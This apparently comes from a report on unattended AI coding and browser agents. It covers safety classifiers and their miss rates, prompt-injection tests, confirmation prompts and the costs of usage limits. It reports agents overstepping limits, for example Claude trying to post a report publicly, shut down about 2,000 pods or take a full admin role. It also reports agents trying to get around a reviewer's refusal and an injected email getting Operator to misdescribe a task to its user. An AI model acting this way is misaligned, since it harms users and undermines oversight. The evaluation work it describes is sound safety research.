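Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. A person who clicks through prompts as these testers did would therefore stop very few commands that the classifier misses.

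The testers were not working in their own code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic addresses this objection with a second analysis, which uses real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that allow such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

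These percentages are hard to interpret because they apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic's post doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making manual approval slightly safer. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or habits. The analysis supports the tester study, but much less strongly than a gap of more than two to one suggests.

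### How often the classifiers miss one

Several tests measured the automatic reviewers' own errors.

| Test | Reviewer | Cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overreaching actions, March | Auto mode | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out, March | Auto mode | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands from the tester study, August | Auto mode | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | Auto mode | Not stated | 7% |
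| Synthetic overreaching actions, April | Auto-review | Not stated | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections, April | Auto-review | Not stated | 0.7% |

The table can't be used to rank the two products, because they were tested on different cases. OpenAI's last figure also covers only three kinds of attack. Including deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

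Anthropic calls the 17% the "honest number". The 52 actions came from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The two stages together blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions, and Anthropic accepted more misses to get that reduction.

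For a long run, the misses add up. If a run contains three overreaching actions and the classifier misses each with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43

With the 11% from the tester study, the chance is 30%. If a person approved the actions as carelessly as the testers did, the chance would be over 99%.

The 43% is a rough estimate because the sample of 52 is small. The true miss rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%, which would put the chance of at least one miss between 25% and 66%. As with the judge in goal mode, mistakes may also cluster around vague instructions, which would make at least one miss less likely but three misses more likely.

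Three such actions may also be a lot for one run. Codex's reviewer refused seven actions in 10,000, a rate of about three in 4,300, and some of those refusals may have been false alarms.

False alarms also add up. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would trigger twenty in about 5,000 ordinary actions. A session that runs for days could therefore reach the limit of twenty blocks and have to wait for its user, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

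Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. It hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and then gave the classifier more information about the project it protects, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a subset of attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic warns that the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

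Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- In a long-running session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.
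- Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

The second case shows how much harm a single approval could cause. The three cases don't show how often auto mode fails, because Anthropic chose them as successes.

### The Trajectory Labs comparison

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode and Auto-review. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections, ten times each, on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data.

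| Model | With automatic review | With no checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% on average for Anthropic's latest models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Claude Code clearly resisted the attacks better than Codex, mostly because of its models. Without any checks, only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded against Claude, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. In Codex, Auto-review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two thirds. The test is therefore better evidence that Auto-review works than that auto mode does.

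Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which lacked the protections that OpenAI and Anthropic build into theirs. It developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so no tested model had an obvious advantage from having seen them. Anthropic notes that shortly before the results appeared, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, which could change them.

The absence of successes in 720 attempts also doesn't rule out risk. Repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent tests, and no successes in 72 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Attackers can also design an attack for one particular product. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that Johann Rehberger, a well-known prompt injection researcher, found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. The average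 over a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to how auto mode would do against an attacker like Rehberger.

### What a careful reviewer gives up

Apart from Rehberger's, the results for auto mode come from Anthropic or companies it hired. Anthropic has an interest in favorable results because fewer interruptions make its agents more useful for long work. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that it let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He prefers to run agents where they can't access data or tools that could do harm.

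Anthropic can reply that both outside companies withheld test cases from it and that it published its own worst figure. Withholding test cases stops a developer from tuning its product to the test, but the developer can still choose which tests to commission and which results to publish.

Anthropic also set a fairly low standard, asking whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It wrote in March that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who really checks each command. A reviewer who caught 95% of dangerous actions would miss at least one of three about 14% of the time, compared with 43% for the classifier. The tester study suggests that few people stay that attentive for 50 prompts, and users can't review prompts while they are asleep.

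Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and some of its customers do. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each command by hand. Zhou reviews anything Claude writes to his colleagues before it is sent.

Users can do this without giving up auto mode by writing a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands, such as pushing code, and letting the classifier handle the rest. People might read a rare prompt more carefully than the fiftieth in a row, but the tester study didn't examine that.

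Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under the new default than under the old one. Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Anthropic also says that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests, but this compares people who had chosen the mode with people who hadn't.

The change may matter most for beginners, who now start with automatic approval instead of moving to it as they gain experience. They miss the hours of watching that may have taught experienced users when to step in.

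## Confirmation prompts and user takeover in browser and computer-use agents

Version control can undo most of a coding agent's mistakes, but not a message sent or a purchase made by an agent that operates a browser or desktop. Developers at first made these agents stop and ask the user at many points. In 2026 they loosened or automated many of these stops so the agents could do more while the user was away.

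### The screen-action loop

An agent asked to reorder printer ink takes a screenshot, acts, and takes a new screenshot, repeating this loop through the search box, product page, basket and checkout. Some agents can also use the browser's developer tools to read a page's underlying structure, including the names of its buttons and fields. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes a separate administrator control for this access.

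Working from screenshots causes mistakes that coding agents rarely make. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator nearly always read long codes off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and got characters wrong. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts. GPT-4o, the model it was built on, succeeded in 86% of attempts in the original version of the test, which didn't require using a screen.

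To find out how often Operator would harm its users by accident, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected people to request. The agent made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious:

- an email to the wrong person
- two cases in which it removed email labels in bulk
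- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- a food order with the wrong item.

A shop may refund the food, but nobody can make the recipient unread the email.

### Confirmation, takeover and watch mode

OpenAI designed three ways for Operator to involve its user. The most common was a confirmation prompt. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes Operator's instructions, which the researcher Johann Rehberger obtained. They required the agent to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before intermediate steps. In the ink example, the agent could fill the basket by itself but had to ask before placing the order.

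Operator asked the user to take over the browser to enter passwords and payment details. In *Introducing Operator research preview*, OpenAI promised that the agent would neither collect nor screenshot what the user entered during a takeover. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* reports a similar assurance for Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent. When the user hands control back, the agent can resume with a screenshot of the page now open. The model never receives the password, but it now has access to the account and can read and do much of what its owner can.

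OpenAI's watch mode paused Operator on sensitive sites such as email whenever the user became inactive or left the page. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent had entered such a site, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). If the agent took an hour to sort an inbox, the user would have had to stay active on the page for that hour.

An early user quoted by Futurism found Operator too slow and complained that it "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, ChatGPT agent could sometimes continue if the user didn't respond to a request for feedback, but it needed the user's input for certain steps, such as checking out a shopping cart.

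### How reliably the agents ask

OpenAI measures how often an agent asks for confirmation when it is required to, a metric called recall. It tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action.

| Model | General confirmations | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
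| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The last three rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The tests may have changed between reports, so small differences between the 2025 and 2026 figures mean little. Still, general recall has barely changed in eighteen months, while the tasks people give agents have become much longer.

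If a run requires ten general confirmations and the agent asks for each with a probability of 93%, the chance that it skips at least one is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

An agent that asks for confirmation before 98% of financial transactions has an 18% chance of skipping at least one confirmation in ten transactions. These figures are not accident rates, because a skipped confirmation does no harm if the agent was about to do the right thing. They may also be too high, since OpenAI found that many of ChatGPT agent's apparent failures were errors in the test and that it actually asked more than 91% of the time.

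OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. This is close to the 92% recall, so the estimate makes sense only if users catch nearly every mistake the agent shows them. With 92% recall and perfectly attentive users, 0.4 of the five serious mistakes in 100 tasks would remain. If users caught only 13.6% of the mistakes they were shown, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous coding commands, about 4.4 of the five would still happen.

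The figure for browser agents probably lies between these. A person can check the recipient of an email more easily than a shell command, and most people care more about their own inbox than about a test project. But OpenAI's recall figures measure only how often the agent asks for confirmation when it should, not how carefully the user checks the request.

### What each product asks about and what it refuses

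A developer can also have the agent refuse an action, which works even if the user approves every prompt without reading it. Operator declined banking transactions, and OpenAI barred it from buying or selling stocks. In a synthetic test, it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 92% and 98% for two versions of Operator.

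Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits its browser extension from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files and messages, even with the user's approval. This keeps users from losing money to mistaken orders, but it also prevents them from having Claude buy things they want.

| Product | Asks the user before | Refuses or cannot do | Works while the user is away |
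|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Purchases, messages, deletions, and logins by takeover | Banking transactions, stock trades | Only on ordinary sites, until it needs an answer |
| ChatGPT agent | Consequential actions such as purchases and emails | Gambling, account transfers, regulated goods | As with Operator |
| Claude in Chrome | Every action in Manual mode, and sensitive ones in any mode | Purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions | In Auto mode, until it has to ask |
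| ChatGPT's cloud browser | New sites by default, and consequential actions | Sign-ins and payments at launch | Yes, even with the user's computer off |
| Codex computer use | Each new app, and possibly sensitive actions | Terminal apps, administrator logins, security prompts | Yes, including on a locked Mac |

Google's Project Mariner began in December 2024 as a Chrome extension. It could act only in the tab the user had open, and it asked the user before buying anything. In May 2025, Google moved it to virtual machines in the cloud, where it could work on several tasks while the user did something else.

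Developers using Anthropic's original computer use feature supplied the computer and the surrounding software, so they had much of the say in when to involve a person. OpenAI similarly lets developers write their own confirmation policy for computer use, although its rules for high-risk actions still apply. An agent built on a model with 93% recall may therefore ask for confirmation much less often than the model did in testing, if its developer wanted fewer interruptions.

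AI browsers put an agent in the program people already use for banking and email. ITPro reports that security researchers found serious flaws in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, within days of its release, including one that allowed prompt injection. Analysts at the consultancy Gartner advised companies to ban AI browsers.

### From watched to unattended use

In May 2026, OpenAI let Codex operate a Mac with its screen off and locked. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) describes how a user can send a task from a phone and have Codex use the apps on a computer at home. OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains the steps:

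1. The user switches on locked use, and Codex installs a plug-in that takes part in the Mac's unlocking process.
2. When a task needs an app, the plug-in checks that the request comes from an active, trusted turn.
3. Codex unlocks the Mac for a short time and covers every display.
4. If anyone touches the keyboard or pointer, Codex locks the Mac again and stops unlocking it until the user does so by hand.

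These safeguards protect the computer from someone physically at the machine, but not from a wrong click by the agent or a hostile web page. For those risks, OpenAI relies on app approvals, prompts that may appear before sensitive actions, and advice to "stay present" when a task involves accounts, payments or passwords. That advice is hard to reconcile with a feature meant for people who are away from their computers.

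ChatGPT's cloud browser, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, doesn't need the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the launch version could work in the background but stopped at any page requiring a login or payment. OpenAI later allowed logins. Notebookcheck points out that the cookies that keep the browser signed in are now stored on a remote machine the user can't see, and that such a cookie can give access to an account without a password or second factor.

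OpenAI kept the confirmation prompt for consequential actions. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* found that this prompt was separate from the permission to visit a site, which users can loosen. By default, ChatGPT asks before using a new site. Users can instead let it judge the site's relevance and risk. They can also allow every site, though OpenAI discourages this.

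Approvals have also come to cover more. Codex users can save an "Always allow" approval for an app or a website. An ordinary website approval can last for a whole turn or conversation, depending on the settings. This permitted little when a turn took a few minutes, but in a nine-hour turn, one click at the start can cover all of the agent's activity on the site.

Automatic review has replaced many of the remaining prompts. Claude's newer Chrome side panel defaults to an Auto mode much like the one in Claude Code. OpenAI also offers automatic review for eligible browser actions. Anthropic still recommends that users stay close, or return to Manual mode, when a task involves money, important files or messages in their name.

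Anthropic's guide to Claude in Chrome also describes a Skip mode, in which Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions. But the same guide lists actions that require the user's permission in every mode, such as granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information. Because these descriptions conflict, it is safer to assume that Claude won't ask for permission in Skip mode.

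Watch mode seems to have disappeared. OpenAI's guides to locked use and to the first version of the cloud browser describe no equivalent, although both features suit the kind of task that once required the user's presence. Companies can set their own limits, but banning locked use on Macs does not turn it off for employees who have already enabled it.

### Do confirmations protect users?

The best evidence that they do comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and gave them tasks that had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions but could each be solved safely. It compared the models with and without a written policy on when to ask the user.

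| Share of tasks with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The confirmation policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal, especially with purchases. It helped GPT-6 Astra much less, because Astra already avoided most bad outcomes. Astra without the policy did better overall than Sol with it, so replacing the model was more effective than adding confirmations. The policy didn't reduce Astra's data leaks at all. A purchase has an obvious final button, but an agent can reveal private information in an ordinary-looking form field and may not recognise that it should ask first.

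OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. The comparison also depends on what the user does after the agent asks for confirmation. If asking counts as a safe outcome in the test, the results rely on the user being attentive, as did the 90% estimate for Operator.

#### When the page is hostile

Prompt injection is a harder test for confirmation prompts, because an attacker can influence what the agent asks the user as well as what it does. In one of OpenAI's examples of a successful defence, the user had asked Operator to check their email, and one message told the agent to complete a survey. Operator stopped to ask for confirmation, but described the survey as something "you requested me to complete". The prompt gave the user a chance to stop the attack, but a user who trusted that description would have approved.

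OpenAI calls confirmations "speed bumps" for attackers and combines them with other defences. Without protection, Operator was susceptible in 62% of 31 test scenarios, and training and instructions reduced this to 23%. OpenAI also added a monitor that paused the agent at suspicious screens. It caught 76 of 77 attacks but also paused the agent on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. At that rate, an agent that views 300 screens has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. A false alarm is a small annoyance if the user is watching, but it can leave an unattended run paused all night.

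Newer models resist attacks much better. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of injections hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan tested both models in coding, tool use and computer use, with 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. An agent that reads email all week gives attackers many attempts, so the 8.5% figure is a better guide to the risk of a long run than the success rate of a single attack.

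Another weakness of automatic review is that the agent may try to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested this with a set of office tasks that started just after the reviewer had blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of cases, mostly by repeating a similar action, while Astra never did.

#### Agents that are always on

OpenAI tested confirmations in much longer use before it launched "dots" on 29 September 2026. A dot is an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and browser, which handles recurring work and follows up by email, text message or Slack. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and revised it after testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for approval. The revised policy worked in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

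In the largest injection test, OpenAI sent dots 16,600 malicious emails among 33,400 harmless ones, and no attack succeeded. The emails came in 100 batches, each sent to a single dot. Since attacks within a batch aren't independent, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per batch. An OpenAI model also wrote all the attacks, and human attackers may think of others.

Dots did worse when their authority changed between tasks than when they were attacked. OpenAI gave each dot a series of related tasks and often changed what it was allowed to do without the user saying so, leaving the dot to infer the new limits from business records and earlier decisions. The dot exceeded its authority in 8.6% of cases with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated none of these violations as severe. They typically involved carrying information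 from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. A confirmation policy gives little protection against this kind of mistake, because an agent that wrongly treats an action as permitted is unlikely to ask for confirmation.

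## Usage limits and the cost of continuous use

Most individual users pay a flat monthly price, which is sustainable for providers as long as people use their agents only part of the time. Someone who works with a coding agent for 40 hours a week leaves it idle for the other 128. An unattended agent can use its provider's computing power for all 168 hours, and its owner can run several at once. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) describes a growing conflict between power users, who want agents that run constantly, and AI companies, which want to control their costs and capacity.

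### How cost builds up

In a long run, most of the tokens the model reads are history it has already read. According to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, output costs about five times as much as input, reading text from the prompt cache costs a tenth of the input price, and writing it there the first time costs up to twice the input price. Since the history keeps growing, one long session costs more than the same work spread over several short ones.

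Running agents in parallel multiplies token use because each agent re-reads its own history. Anthropic estimates that a team of agents working in plan mode uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session. Each agent keeps using tokens until it exits.

Waiting can also be expensive, because the cache expires. Suppose a session on Claude Fable 5.2 has 200,000 tokens of history, and a scheduled check runs every ten minutes. At Anthropic's price of $0.20 per million cached tokens, re-reading the history costs 4 cents per check, or about $6 a day. If the cache has expired, the model must process the history again at $8 per million tokens, which costs at least $1.60 per check, or $230 a day.

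Claude Code keeps the cache for an hour on a subscription, but for only five minutes once the user has used up the plan's allowance and is paying for extra usage. The overnight check in this example would therefore cost 40 times as much once its owner started paying for each token. An owner who knows about the setting can restore the one-hour cache.

### What 52 minutes cost

*Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* (Willison, 2026) describes a session in which Codex worked for 52 minutes to build a small video game about thieving raccoons, using a mode that relies heavily on subagents. Willison has a subscription, but a cost-tracking tool estimated that the session would have cost $23.28 at list prices. The breakdown below uses the prices OpenAI announced in June, which Willison quotes.

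| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 700,700 | $5.00 | $3.50 |
| Cached input | 32.5 million | $0.50 | $16.25 |
| Output | 148,000 | $30.00 | $4.44 |

The session cost $24.19 in total, slightly more than the tool's estimate. Re-reading accounts for about two thirds of the total. Without caching, the same session would have cost about $170.

At $23.28 for 52 minutes, an agent costs about $27 an hour. Running it continuously for 30 days would cost

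(30 × 24 × 60 / 52) × $23.28 ≈ $19,300

A $200 subscription would cover about seven and a half hours at that rate.

This estimate extrapolates from one session with many subagents. Anthropic's harness for the game-making program cost a similar $33 an hour, but the 16 agents that wrote the C compiler cost only about $3.70 each per hour if they worked around the clock, and more if they didn't. Even at $3.70 an hour, one agent running continuously would cost about $2,700 a month, 13 times the price of the subscription.

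List prices include the provider's profit, so its own costs are lower. But one continuous user can still use more than many light users combined. Suppose 100 people each pay $200 a month, or $20,000 in total. If 99 of them each use $100 worth of the model at list price and the last runs an agent like Willison's without a break, the group uses about $29,200 worth, and that one person accounts for two thirds of it.

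Companies that pay by use typically spend far less than this. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code at about $13 per developer per active day, with 90% of users below $30. An earlier version of its guidance, *Manage costs effectively*, gave $6 and $12. Longer runs may have contributed to the increase, but so may newer models and more parallel sessions. A session like Willison's would use up $13 in about half an hour.

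### Anthropic's weekly limits

Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers on 28 July 2025 and applied them from 28 August. Subscribers already had a limit that reset every five hours, but someone who kept an agent running could use a fresh allowance almost five times a day.

Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for the limits in an email to subscribers, reproduced in its *Claude Code weekly rate limits* (2025). Some users were breaking the rules by sharing accounts or reselling access. Others were running Claude "24/7 in the background", which Anthropic described as an advanced usage pattern that strained capacity for everyone. In a public statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic added that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". One or two agents would cost roughly that much at the rate of Willison's Codex session.

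Engadget's *Anthropic is rate limiting Claude Code* reports Anthropic's estimate that the weekly limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers. One limit covered all use, and a second covered Claude Opus 4, then the company's most expensive model. Anthropic told users of its $100 plan to expect 140 to 280 hours of the cheaper Sonnet 4 and 15 to 35 hours of Opus 4 a week. For the $200 plan, VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* gives 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 of Opus 4.

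The $200 plan appeared to allow at least one Sonnet agent to run continuously, since its weekly allowance of Sonnet hours exceeded the 168 hours in a week. The allowance presumably assumed ordinary use, with pauses, so an agent that never stopped would have used it up sooner. Still, the limits restricted parallel agents and the use of Opus much more than a single Sonnet agent. The $200 plan also offered only about 1.7 times as many Sonnet hours as the $100 plan.

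In a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's email, several users objected that 5% was a lot of people. One pointed out that many subscribers to any online service barely use it, so the share among working developers was probably higher. Users also complained that they couldn't see how much of their allowance was left, though Claude Code now shows usage against the plan's limits. Some feared losing the tool for days, while others welcomed the limits as a way to keep the service working for everybody.

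### Towards payment by use

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic adds weekly limits | Continuous background use, account sharing, reselling |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's subscriptions stop covering OpenClaw | Capacity, and usage that the plans "weren't built for" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic temporarily raises Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% | None on its help page |
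| June 2026 | Anthropic pauses a plan to charge separately for scripted use | None on its help page |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 requires pay-as-you-go credits on the $20 plan | High expected demand, given when the model launched |
| September 2026 | Anthropic replaces the 50% increase with a permanent 25% | None, but a promise of "more visibility and control" |
| October 2026 | Anthropic adds monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans | None on its help page |
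| 2026, month unclear | Google adds credits to its AI plans for use in its coding tool Antigravity | More control for users, and room to scale |

The April change affected continuous use most directly. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run all day, and many people had connected it to a Claude subscription. From 4 April they had to pay for that use separately, according to an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). Anthropic offered each subscriber a one-time credit worth one month's subscription. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs could rise to 50 times their previous level.

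Weekly limits already capped what these subscribers could use. Anthropic probably needed another rule because a flat price relies on most people leaving part of their allowance unused, whereas an agent that runs continuously can use all of it. OpenClaw may also have been inefficient. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's next release made better use of caching, thanks to changes written by Boris Cherny, the Anthropic employee who had announced the cut-off.

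OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, suspected a commercial motive and accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own product, then shutting out the open-source alternative. Steinberger was not a neutral critic, since he had joined OpenAI, which still supported OpenClaw. But his explanation and Anthropic's could both be true, because the rule saved capacity and also favoured Anthropic's own tools.

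Google seems to have acted earlier and more harshly. In the forum thread *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a user complained that paying customers were waking up to find themselves locked out. The user cited Anthropic as more tolerant, so the complaint probably predates Anthropic's own rule. A reply in another thread, *Google AI Ultra changed limits?*, mentions Google's credits.

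Anthropic then announced in *Run Claude Code programmatically* that, from 15 June, scripted runs would draw on their own monthly credit, separate from interactive use. This would have put a separate price on the runs most likely to be unattended. But the company paused the change on 15 June, according to *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), so scripted runs still use the ordinary allowance when the user signs in with a subscription. Anthropic also wrote that third-party apps still draw on plan limits, which is hard to reconcile with the April rule unless it refers only to apps built with Anthropic's own software kit.

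The September change raised the standard weekly limit but left users with less than the temporary increase had given them. If the standard limit was 100, the temporary increase took it to 150 from 13 May (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). The new permanent limit is 125, which is 17% less than 150. Anthropic gave both percentages, but Reece (2026) had to read the announcement several times before concluding that it was "actually bad news". *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) points out that the temporary increase had four end dates in four months. By then, many users were treating 150 as normal.

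Large customers have gone further towards paying by use. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans*, its current usage-based Enterprise plans include no allowance. GitHub Copilot was already counting "premium requests" in July 2025, when a user in the Hacker News discussion described nervously watching them accumulate. The table covers only Anthropic and Google, so it doesn't show how far GitHub, OpenAI or Cursor have moved towards charging by use.

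### When a run reaches a limit

A run that reaches a usage limit generally pauses unless its owner has agreed to pay more. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, Claude Code blocks further requests until the limit resets. An agent that uses up its five-hour allowance in the first two hours therefore waits three more, and the wait counts towards the run's wall-clock time.

The user doesn't have to be there when the limit resets. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Code's desktop app has been able to retry the interrupted turn automatically since August 2026, but only after a five-hour limit, not a weekly one. The makers of Happier, a tool that works with Claude Code, Codex and several other agents, advertise that it waits for the reset and resumes the session "with nobody watching".

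Some runs stop partway and can't easily continue. A developer writing for the software company Kurrent describes an agent that reached the organisation's monthly spending limit with about 80% of the work done. The files were safe, but the record of approaches the agent had tried and ruled out was in the session. Without it, a new agent would have repeated the failed attempts.

If the user has switched on usage credits, the run continues at standard API prices, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. It stops when it reaches the user's monthly spending limit or the credits run out. But users can set the limit to "unlimited" and have Anthropic charge their card for more credits whenever the balance gets low.

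### Runaway spending

Goal modes make overspending easier because the agent keeps working until the goal is judged complete. In the title of a Cursor forum thread active in late October 2026, a user reported that a /goal cloud agent "did not stop", worked for six hours and "burned tokens". At the rate of Willison's session, six hours would cost about $160. Another user had asked Cursor to let people limit the cost of each task.

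Software faults can also raise the bill without the agent doing anything unusual. *Claude Code token optimization*, by buildtolaunch, reports that two caching bugs in March 2026 raised token use by a factor of 10 to 20 without warning. The account is second-hand, but the range is plausible. If Claude Code failed to read from the cache, each repeated token would cost 10 times as much at the normal input price, and up to 20 times as much if the server wrote it to the cache again.

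A token budget, such as the one in Codex's goal mode, limits what a run can cost but doesn't fix the amount, because prices differ by token type. On GPT-5.6 Sol, ten million tokens cost $5 if they are all cached input and $300 if they are all output. A user who wants a dollar limit has to set it on the account, where it covers all of the month's runs together. An experimental run that goes wrong early in the month could therefore use up the whole month's limit.

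### A brake or a price?

Anthropic introduced its usage limits to protect capacity, and they are poorly suited to supervising agents because they are based on token use rather than risk. An agent can delete a database with very few tokens, while one that checks a website twice a day could run unattended for months without reaching any limit. A limit can also interrupt an agent partway through a change that would have been safer to finish.

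Recent changes have also made the limits less of an obstacle to long runs. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic renamed its $200 plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts, as EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports. The weekly limit stayed the same, so a verified user can now use the whole week's allowance in one uninterrupted run. Individual subscribers who need more can buy discounted credit bundles worth up to $2,000 a month, according to Anthropic. At the rate of Willison's session, $2,000 in credits would pay for about three days of continuous work.

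Price is the only limit for a user with unlimited credits and automatic top-ups. A high price discourages some runs, since few people will pay $27 an hour for an agent that has no useful work. But it has the least effect on companies with large budgets, which can also afford to run the most agents.

A fixed spending limit interrupts a long run. Usage credits are off until the user enables them, and a $100 limit would stop an agent like Willison's after less than four hours of paid work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then asks individual subscribers whether to raise or remove the limit. In a company, an employee without billing access has to ask an administrator for more credits, and Claude Code doesn't send that request from a scripted run. Someone therefore has to return before the work can continue, but they can decide whether to spend more without looking at what the agent has done.

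## What developers said about supervision, and what went wrong

OpenAI's guide to goal mode describes a goal as "a background task you don't need to monitor". The guide also tells users to have Codex work in checkpoints, keep a progress log and send short reports on what it has verified and what remains. It advises users to tighten the goal if the reports become vague. Following this advice requires some monitoring, because users have to read the reports to notice that they have become vague.

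OpenAI justifies leaving Codex unsupervised by saying that it stops once it is confident that it has met the stopping condition. But that condition only determines when a run ends, so it doesn't prevent Codex from running a harmful command before then.

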